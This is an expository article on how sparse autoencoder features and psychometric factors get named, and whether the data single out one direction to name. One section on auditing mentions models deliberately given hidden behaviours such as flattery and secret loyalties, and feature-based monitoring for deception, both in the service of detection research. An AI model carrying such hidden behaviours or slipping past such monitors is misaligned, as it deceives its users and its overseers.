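# Naming latent features that have no obvious human concept

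## What a feature label is and how it can lack a referent

A feature label is a short phrase in ordinary language, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "sadness", that names one recurring pattern of activity inside a neural network. Researchers write these labels as part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network. The people who build a network design how it learns but don't specify which patterns it will learn, so researchers have to find the patterns before they can name them.

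An everyday word often seems to fit a feature, but sometimes none does. A network that outperforms human experts may rely on distinctions that nobody has yet needed a word for. Psychologists face a similar problem in psychometrics. For more than a century, they have inferred unobservable abilities and traits from correlations among test scores, and they have argued over what to call them and whether the names refer to anything. Much of what they have learned about naming also applies to networks.

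### From activations to a dictionary of features

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Each number doesn't necessarily stand for one thing, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common explanation called the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a layer represents many more things than it has numbers, so each thing gets its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The survey treats this as only a hypothesis because neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

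A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. Each direction it finds is a feature, and the full set for one layer is a dictionary. The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every feature: a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus an offset, with zero in place of any negative result. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results (plus a constant), which gives a rebuilt version of the activation. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

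‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, the z's are the strengths of the m features, and λ is a number that the researcher sets. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes the strengths to be "sparse", meaning that most of them are zero. Every direction must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the dictionary sparser.

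Suppose the activation x = (3, 10, 8.5) is reconstructed from a dictionary of five features: a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Feature a at strength 5 contributes (3, 4, 0), and feature b at strength 10 contributes (0, 6, 8). Their sum is (3, 10, 8), which misses the last number by 0.5. With λ set to 1, the total is 0.25 for the squared error plus 15 for the strengths, or 15.25. The three axes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but they need strengths of 3, 10 and 8.5, for a total of 21.5. Because of the penalty on strengths, the reconstruction from a and b has the lower total even though it is slightly wrong.

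Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on a given token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the dictionary may have missed up to 35% of the variance in that layer. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

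(The word "feature" has had other uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in general and the nodes of circuits alongside the elements of an SAE's dictionary, and describes the last as the dominant current meaning.)

### Where the words come from

An SAE yields directions and strengths but no words, so someone has to look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and write down what they have in common. With millions of features, another language model usually does this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A program sorts documents by how strongly the feature responds to them, samples ten from across the range, cuts each to a snippet around the token where the feature is strongest, and marks every token on which the feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum.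 A small Gemini model then reads the snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words. To score the description, the model is given a second prompt and predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the feature responds to other documents.

This procedure always produces a phrase, because a model given snippets and asked for a description will describe something. The phrase may not have a referent, a thing in the network that it stands for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may have or lack, and an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Using a label of a few words means assuming that the feature is interpretable in this sense and that readers already have the concept.

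### The factor model beside the decoder

Psychologists reach their unseen variables by way of a very similar equation, the factor model:

x = Λf + ε

Suppose a thousand students each sit ten exams. The list x contains one student's ten scores, and the list f contains that student's standing on a few factors, which are unobserved variables the analyst posits to explain why the scores correlate. There might be two factors, which the analyst hopes to call verbal and mathematical ability. The table Λ has a row for each exam and a column for each factor, and its entries, the loadings, are each factor's weight in each score. The last term, ε, is the part of each score unique to that exam, including measurement error.

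Under the model, these unique parts do not correlate with one another or with the factors, so all the correlation between exams comes through the factors. If all variables are standardized and algebra and geometry load only on one factor, at 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in algebra scores, and the other 36% is unique to algebra.

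In the same notation the SAE's decoder is x ≈ Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction.

| | SAE decoder | Factor model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the equation rebuilds | One activation | One person's test scores |
| What a name attaches to | A feature, with its direction | A factor, with its column of loadings |
| Amount present in one case | Strength, zero or positive, mostly zero | Factor score, positive or negative |
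| What is left over | Reconstruction error, with no assumed structure | Unique parts, uncorrelated across tests |
| How many | More features than numbers in the activation | Fewer factors than tests |

The resemblance goes beyond notation. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), an early application of dictionary learning to language models, called the directions it found "transformer factors".

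The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is how many factors or features each method uses. In *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) state the model with at most as many factors as variables, and in practice analysts want far fewer because they aim to summarise. An SAE has more features than the layer has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats this surplus as essential because, if superposition is real, a smaller dictionary could not hold everything the layer represents. It also warns against reading an SAE's output as "the" unique set of features. A psychologist may thus have five names to defend, each based on many tests, while an interpretability researcher has millions, most of which no human will ever check.

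Factors get their names much as features do. Analysts look for what the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called simple structure, in which each test loads heavily on a few factors and hardly at all on the rest, because this makes the factors easy to label. Then they read the tests with the highest loadings on each factor. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, a recent study of symptom questionnaires, a factor could be named only if at least four items had loadings above 0.30. The first author proposed a label based on the content of those items, giving most weight to the highest loadings, and the final author reviewed it. The study describes its labels as a convenience for presenting the results. A feature label may also be no more than a convenience, though few readers would guess this.

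### Four ways to lack a referent

Some bad labels are simply mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose public label is "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written to fit that label failed to activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The labeller made the error, and a better phrase in plain English fixes it. The harder cases are those where the problem is in the feature, the vocabulary or the reader's concepts.

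In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) draw two overlapping sets, H for the concepts humans have and M for the concepts machines have. The overlap contains the shared concepts, H−M contains those only humans have, and M−H contains those only machines have.

A feature may belong to neither set, because it is an artefact of one training run. An SAE starts from random numbers fixed by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. Suppose that a second run on the toy example produced the features (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 0.76, 0.65). At strengths of 3 and about 13.1, they rebuild (3, 10, 8.5) almost exactly. Their total strength is about 16.1, close to the 15.25 for a and b. A label for b would then name something that the second dictionary does not contain. Real training uses a vast number of activations, which reduces the number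 of dictionaries that fit. But *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction when features outnumber dimensions, and that even with perfect, noiseless data, only strong assumptions guarantee recovery of the true one.

Other features are stable but only approximate a human concept. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs systematically from the human one. The difference shows in the extension, the set of inputs on which a feature is active or to which a word applies. A feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "transit infrastructure" is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges,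 but also on wormholes. It is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations might fit the label poorly because activation strength reflects the model's confidence or closeness to a central example, because the SAE separated its features imperfectly, or because the label itself is slightly wrong, which is the only one of these explanations that concerns wording.

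People can recognise some regularities at once but have no word for them. English, for example, has no word for what Dutch calls *gezelligheid*, a certain warmth and cosiness in company. A later version of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports features that are active at a particular position in a list, whether the list consists of numbers, letters or first names. They are inactive on the first line of a series of lists, probably because nothing marks the text as a series until the second line. Anyone can follow that description, and the concept lies inside H. But English has no word for it, and any single existing word would refer to something else.

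Machine-only concepts (M−H) are the most speculative of the four. The standard example is the 37th move of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may have been based on a general pattern that people had not thought of. One move is weak evidence for a concept, since deep search can find a strong move without any general idea behind it. Work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the machine, provides stronger evidence for machine-only concepts.

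These cases have no sharp boundaries between them. Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts people and machines seem to share would prove different on careful inspection. Taken strictly, that would leave almost no shared concepts and make every label approximate. It seems more useful to say that words fit features to varying degrees, and to keep "machine-only" for features whose extension no human concept comes close to covering.

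Whether M−H will grow or shrink is in dispute. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between machine and human concepts could narrow only while machines were catching up, and that a system which does what no human can is likely to widen it again. They reject the view that scale closes the gap, which holds that models' concepts must be converging on ours because models that could barely write a paragraph now write good code and email. Their argument has some force, but superhuman performance can also come from applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently than any person could. Finding out how much of M−H a given model contains requires looking inside it.

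### What a search by label can miss

An AI safety auditor who wants to know whether a model is prepared to deceive its users cannot read through millions of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes its dictionaries as too large to inspect exhaustively and relies on automatic labels as a kind of "variable name" to search them. Such a search can find a feature only if its label names what the auditor is looking for. In the paper's coverage check, the search missed even ordinary concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the search found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A borough counted as found only if a model-written label singled it out, so some of the missed boroughs may have features that were poorly labeled.

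Monitoring also tends to start from human concepts. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes choosing a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, picking out SAE features for them by contrasting pairs of texts, and then flagging training transcripts on which those features were unusually active. This method doesn't require the labels to be right, but it does require somebody to have thought of the concept. Anthropic also added features that its staff noticed while reading individual transcripts, which broadens the coverage somewhat, though a feature still has to look notable to a person to be included.

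Sometimes a feature has no label. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data, looked up its four most important features in the public database Neuronpedia. One had no description, and three had no record of the inputs that activated them, so nobody could check any description they had.

Filters can remove unnamed features before an auditor sees them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding them. Its SAE tool discarded any token at which a language model judged that the active features shared no common theme, on the assumption that these were probably noise. This is a sensible filter, but it would also tend to discard a set of features whose common theme has no human description. The SAE tool gave the investigator little benefit on any type of model.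 A lack of words cannot be the main reason, because the planted behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalties, all have plain English names.

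## Checking that the data single out one direction to name

A factor name or feature label describes one direction, so it makes sense to check that the data support that direction over others before judging the wording. In factor analysis they often don't, because a different set of factors, with quite different names, can explain the same test scores equally well. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1930s. The conditions that remove the problem in factor analysis are close to those an SAE needs.

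### Two descriptions of the same four tests

Suppose that a vocabulary test and a reading test both load 0.7 on one factor and 0.4 on another. A puzzle test and a map test both load 0.7 and −0.4 on the same two factors. All four tests load equally on the first factor, so an analyst would probably call it "general ability". The second factor raises verbal scores and lowers spatial ones, so "verbal minus spatial" would be a reasonable name.

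These loadings determine the correlations between the tests. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. A and B correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65, and so do C and D. A verbal test and a spatial test correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33.

We can replace the two factors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1. This rotates the axes by 45° (their order and sign are arbitrary). A and B now each load (0.7 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.78 on the first factor and (0.7 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.21 on the second. C and D each load 0.21 on the first and 0.78 on the second. The obvious names are now "verbal" and "spatial", but the correlations are still 0.78² + 0.21² = 0.65 within each pair and 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33 across pairs.

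The two descriptions also predict the same test scores for every student, apart from the part unique to each test. For example, a student one standard deviation above average on both of the original factors has high general ability and leans verbal in the first description. In the second, the same student scores 1.41 on verbal ability and exactly average on spatial ability. Both descriptions predict a score of 1.1 on test A and 0.3 on test C.

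The same thing happens at any angle and with any number of factors. A rotation corresponds to an orthogonal matrix R, which means that R multiplied by its transpose R′ gives the identity matrix. Inserting RR′ into the factor model therefore changes nothing:

x = Λf + ε = (ΛR)(R′f) + ε

The new loadings are ΛR and the new factors are R′f. The factors' contribution to the correlations is now ΛRR′Λ′, which equals the original ΛΛ′. Testing more students makes the correlations more precise but doesn't help choose the angle.

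### Choosing the rotation with the most zeros

Thurstone looked for the rotation with simple structure, an idea he complained had met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". His 1947 version had five criteria, which *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints. Roughly, every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have several tests with zero loadings. For any two factors, several tests should load on one but not the other, and only a few should load on both. A plot of one factor's loadings against another's should then show two "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the origin with few points between them. Thurstone refused to interpret any factor before inspecting these plots.

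Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the result by eye. In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula that a computer can maximise and that is still the most popular way to rotate factors. For p tests it is:

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

Here λⱼₖ is the loading of test j on factor k. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is large when some loadings are big and the rest are near zero, and zero when all are the same size.

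In the four-test example, the squared loadings on "general ability" are all 0.49 and those on "verbal minus spatial" are all 0.16, so V = 0. After the 45° rotation, each factor has two squared loadings of 0.605 and two of 0.045, so V = 0.157. At an angle θ from the first description, V is 0.157 × sin²(2θ), which is largest at 45°. Varimax therefore picks the 45° rotation, even though every angle fits the correlations equally well. It also gives the lowest possible score to a factor on which all tests load equally, so it cannot settle the dispute over g, the proposed general factor of intelligence.

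Varimax is an orthogonal rotation, meaning that it keeps the factors uncorrelated. This is a strange thing to require of human abilities. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, write the factors' contribution to the correlations as ΛΦΛ′, where Φ contains the correlations between factors. With this extra freedom, the four tests can have a perfect simple structure, in which each test loads on only one factor:

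| | Original factors | Orthogonal rotation | Oblique rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loadings of A and B | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.81, 0 |
| Loadings of C and D | 0.7, −0.4 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0, 0.81 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Sum of loadings, ignoring signs | 4.40 | 3.96 | 3.22 |
| Likely names | General; verbal minus spatial | Verbal; spatial | Verbal; spatial |

All three columns imply correlations of 0.65 and 0.33. The oblique solution represents the general ability in the correlation of 0.51 between the two factors instead of in the loadings. Someone might want to explain that correlation with a further, more general factor.

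The fourth row of the table is one of the measures that Liu and colleagues study. They raise the size of each loading to a power p between 0 and 1, add up the results, and choose the oblique rotation with the smallest total. They prove that if a perfect simple structure exists and no factor is redundant, that structure is the only minimum, apart from changes in the order and signs of the factors. Smooth criteria typically can't recover exact zeros when some tests load on several factors, because they score a loading near zero almost the same as a loading of exactly zero. Sparse criteria can also give different answers from one another. In an example with seven tests, three of which load on both factors, p = 0.5 recovers the true loadings, while p = 1 gives a solution with fewer zeros. Liu and colleagues say that the two usually give similar results in practice, and recommend starting with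 p = 1 because it is easier to compute.

### Does the rotation put the name there?

These methods all select a rotation because it is easy to read, which usually makes it easy to name as well. If an analyst then reports that the tests revealed a verbal factor, that finding depends partly on the choice of rotation. Someone who expected a general factor could have stopped at the first description and fitted the correlations just as well. In 1956 the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are normally distributed. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asks how we can interpret the factors if rotating them has no consequences.

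Some recent methods openly use the names. Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026), in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*, point out that a factor with few loadings can still make no sense if its items come from unrelated domains. Their method, priorimax, starts with a table of how similar each pair of questionnaire items is, for example in meaning. It then finds the rotation that gives similar items the most similar loadings. On real questionnaires, the rotated loadings agreed well with the items' meanings, which Tuazon and colleagues count as evidence of a link between wording and psychological constructs.

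This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the method chose the rotation to maximise that agreement. It still has some value, because an orthogonal rotation can't move any two tests closer together: in the four-test example, the loadings of A and C are 0.8 apart at every angle. If A and C had nearly identical wording, their loadings would conflict with it under every rotation. Running the same method on shuffled similarities would show how much agreement comes from the maximising alone. In simulations, priorimax recovered the true loadings better than the classical orthogonal rotations, provided that the similarities were a good stand-in for the loadings, which an analyst exploring a new questionnaire doesn't know.

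Another option is to choose which loadings are zero before looking at the data. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues describe this method, confirmatory factor analysis, as having turned simple structure from an exploratory goal into a testable hypothesis. Suppose the analyst predicts that A and B load only on a verbal factor, and C and D only on a spatial one. Then the correlation of A with C times the correlation of B with D must equal the correlation of A with D times the correlation of B with C. Real scores could easily fail this test. But passing it would not prove that "verbal" and "spatial" are the right names, because the original description, with its general factor, gives the same correlations.

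### Why sparse factors are different

Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax can find the true factors, not just convenient ones. They accept Anderson and Rubin's result but point out that it depends on the factors being normally distributed. Two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle. By a theorem that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, independent variables form such a cloud only if they are normally distributed. If the factors are independent and have any other distribution, the shape of the cloud contains information about the axes that is missing from the correlations.

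Suppose two independent factors have mean 0, variance 1, and kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂. Kurtosis here is the average of a factor's fourth power, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Rotating the factors by 45° produces new factors with kurtosis (κ₁ + κ₂ + 6)/4. If the original factors are normal, this is (3 + 3 + 6)/4 = 3, the same as before, so the rotation can't be detected.

Now suppose that each factor is zero for nine students in ten, and is √10 or −√10 with equal probability for the tenth. The variance is still 1, but the kurtosis is 10. After the rotation it falls to (10 + 10 + 6)/4 = 6.5. The fourth powers are largest along the true axes, which makes those axes stand out to varimax, since it rotates toward large fourth powers when applied to students' scores rather than to loadings. The rotated factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because both are non-zero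 whenever exactly one of the original factors is non-zero.

Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3, as long as its first four moments are finite. If the factors are independent and all have a kurtosis above 3, varimax recovers them, up to order and sign, given enough data. Sparse factors appear on a plot as Thurstone's radial streaks, so on this view the old habit of looking for streaks tested whether the rotation meant anything. Thurstone also drew a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle, which he said "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

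How sparse a factor has to be depends on its distribution. For a factor that is either present or absent, the condition holds if fewer than about 21% of cases have it, or more than about 79%. Between those values, varimax can fail, although Rohe and Zeng note that rotations from independent component analysis, a related field, would still work.

Their main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and about 100,000 words, in which the factors behave like topics. Most articles have nothing to do with most topics, so sparse factors are plausible. The plots show clear streaks, which varimax lines up with the axes.

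The argument is harder to apply to psychological tests. Abilities such as verbal skill are closer to a normal distribution than to "usually zero", and they correlate with each other, which violates the independence assumption. The argument can also treat the loadings as random draws that are mostly zero, but then it needs a large number of tests, because Rohe and Zeng's main theorem assumes that the numbers of rows and columns grow together. A typical battery has a few dozen tests at most. Their reply therefore supports rotation as a method but does not justify every factor that psychologists have named with it.

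### When a sparse dictionary is unique

This argument seems to apply well to SAEs, because they are built around sparsity and trained on millions of activations. The training penalty would rule out a rotation that mixes features, because it would turn a few active features into many. But when a dictionary has more features than dimensions, there may be several ways to build the same activation, even if the dictionary is fixed.

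The five-feature dictionary from the previous section, which contained a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the three axes, can represent the same activation in two ways. The activation (8, 4, 0) is 5 times a plus 5 times the first axis. It is also 8 times the first axis plus 4 times the second. Both versions are exact and use two features. The penalty is lower for the first, because its strengths add up to 10 instead of 12, but the penalty is part of the training objective and is not evidence of which features the network used.

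The relevant property of a dictionary is its spark: the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them (with no weight equal to zero) comes to zero. Suppose that at most k features are active at a time. If

spark(D) > 2k

then no activation can have two different descriptions. The reason is short. If two descriptions with k features each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero, which the condition forbids.

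In the five-feature dictionary, no two features are parallel, but feature a lies in the same plane as the first two axes, so the spark is 3. That is enough when one feature is active at a time (3 > 2) but not when two are (3 < 4). The spark can't exceed 4 in three-dimensional space, because any four directions there are dependent. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a dictionary can have a spark of up to 769, which is enough for 384 simultaneously active features, and directions drawn at random almost always reach this maximum.

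The spark condition applies to a known dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same condition is still enough, given enough varied data. If the true dictionary meets the condition, and a second dictionary of the same size reconstructs each data point exactly from at most k features, the two dictionaries can differ only in the order and scaling of their features.

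The proof is simple when k = 1. Suppose the data include one example of each true feature on its own. The second dictionary must also reconstruct each example with a single feature, so each true feature is parallel to a feature in the second dictionary. Two true features can't be parallel to the same one, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. Both dictionaries have the same number of features, so their features match one to one.

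For larger k, the theorem requires data from every possible combination of k features. One version requires k + 1 random examples of each combination. With 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples are enough. With 4,096 features and k = 40, the settings of a fairly small SAE, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. These numbers of examples are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say there is room to improve them. Still, nobody can use this theorem directly to show that a real SAE has found the only possible dictionary.

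Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that a variant called the TopK SAE comes close to meeting the conditions. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, rather than penalising strengths. They tested this on artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. On a scale where 1 means the learned directions match the true ones perfectly, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard SAE scored 0.63.

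That test gave the SAE the right number of features and the right k, which nobody knows for a real network. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK SAE 160 features for 80 true ones, the best matches were still close to the true features (0.95), but separate runs agreed less well (0.77), since several learned features could represent one true feature equally well. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the match with the true features fell to 0.75.

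Real SAEs also rebuild activations imperfectly, so it isn't enough for combinations of features to avoid adding up to exactly zero. They have to stay well away from it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stricter condition called restricted isometry:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The length of the rebuilt activation must be close to the length of the list of strengths, with δ measuring the permitted gap. The classical condition requires this for every possible combination of features, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. Two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and strengths if this weaker condition holds, reconstruction error is low, and features occur in varied enough combinations (for instance, no two always occur together).

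They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough by itself, because with some dictionaries two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different features on some inputs. Labellers work from the inputs on which a feature is active, so two features could point in the same direction and still get different labels.

Nelson and colleagues designed an SAE to meet their conditions, and on one set of artificial data, independent runs activated almost identical features (an overlap of 0.997). On activations from a small language model, the overlap was only 0.375, even though this SAE rebuilt the activations more accurately than the others they tried. They blame the training process, which may not find the best solution. Another explanation may be that the activations lack the sparse structure the theory assumes.

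### What goes wrong without sparsity

All these guarantees assume that the network's own variables are sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a theoretical paper from 2025, says that recovering features requires a limit on how many appear in each data point.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives small examples of what happens otherwise. In one, a network stores three variables in two dimensions, with true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third point in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, so the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest variable now looks weaker than the first. A labeller who relied on the strongest activations would tend to see this feature only where its opposite was absent, and could easily describe it too narrowly.

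In another example, three directions lie 120° apart on a circle, so they add up to zero. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE reports 0.3, 0 and 0. A better encoder would not recover the missing variable, because subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which produces exactly the same activation with fewer features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the extreme case, in which all three are equally active. The activation is then the same as when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

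Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers the true variables in the limit of extreme sparsity, when at most one is active at a time. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows more variables to be active at once, but it assumes that a correct sparse description has been found, whereas a standard SAE can use only one weighted sum and a cut-off to compute each feature. Shi and colleagues caution that negative results of this kind apply to particular models and don't show that every trained dictionary fails. They add that the positive theorems help only if their assumptions hold for the activations in question, and that a recognisable label is not evidence that they do.

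A sparse output from an SAE isn't evidence that the data single out one direction, because the SAE can impose the sparsity itself. A TopK SAE with k = 40, for example, activates at most 40 features on any input, including random noise. A rotation, by contrast, can't create streaks that the data lack, so streaks found after a rotation are evidence of structure in the data. Accurate reconstruction from a few features is better evidence than sparsity alone, but a network whose variables lie on a smooth curve can also produce it.

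*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, another paper from 2025, trained SAEs on points around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, the SAE "tiled" the circle, with each feature covering its own arc, and more features gave a slightly lower loss. If the points are evenly spread, rotating all the features together by a few degrees gives an equally good dictionary. This is the same situation as Thurstone's unconvincing circle, except that the SAE still returns a sparse answer, and a labeller will find something to say about each arc.

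Language models seem to contain such curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for concepts such as days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday towards Thursday smoothly changed the model's predictions, so the curve affects what the model does. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several tilings can represent the same curve equally well, and that inspecting one direction at a time will reveal no meaning or suggest a false one.

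One proposed method is to look for groups of features that tend to be active together or tend to exclude each other. On artificial data, this recovered the original curves without any labels. In a language model, a name such as "day of the week" might then apply to a group of features, so each direction wouldn't need its own name. The grouping is less reliable when one feature responds to parts of several curves, which Bhalla and colleagues found to be a problem in practice.

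## Checking that the feature reappears in a second training run

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries depend on conditions that nobody can confirm for a real network. Researchers can instead retrain the SAE and check whether the same features come back. If a feature appears in only one run, its label may describe that run rather than the network.

### Matching features between runs

Researchers train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they have to match features across SAEs by direction. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For features of length one, the cosine similarity is the dot product.

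In the toy example from the first section, one run used a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a second run produced (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 0.76, 0.65). The cosine of b and c is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.98. Feature a has a cosine of only 0.6 with (1, 0, 0) and 0.61 with c. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. By that rule, b reappears as c, in a slightly different direction, and a doesn't reappear.

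A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 46°. Unrelated directions are rarely that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where they are nearly always close to right angles. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated a whole dictionary at random and compared it with another, and no feature reached 0.7. The threshold therefore excludes coincidences, but it doesn't guarantee that matched features are alike. A feature can match one in a second run, which matches one in a third, while the first and third are at right angles.

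The figure of 0.7 comes from exploratory work. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to compare SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used 0.4 for SAEs on a Google model. A stricter threshold makes every SAE look less stable, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that varying it didn't change which types looked most stable.

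There are two ways to pair the features. Best-match pairing gives each feature its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several features share the same neighbour. One-to-one pairing gives every feature its own partner and maximises the total similarity. Suppose two features have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the same feature in the other run, and 0.1 with everything else. Best-match pairing counts both as reappearing, while one-to-one pairing counts only the first. The choice made little difference in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, where the two methods produced sets of matched features that overlapped by 98%.

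With more than two runs, each feature gets a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other runs that contain a match for it. A feature with matches in 57 of 95 other runs has a rate of 0.6.

### How many features come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of its features also appeared in a second run with a different random seed. For an SAE with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, the figure was 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

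Paulo and Belrose use a stricter definition of a shared feature than most. Each feature has a second direction, made up of the weights the encoder uses to compute its strength. They required both directions to have a cosine of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner feature.

Some features had accurate, specific labels but failed this test because the second run had nothing like them. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

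In a larger study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active on each token. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The rates clustered at these two extremes, with about 52% of features stable and 10% unstable, but the other 38% fell in between. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

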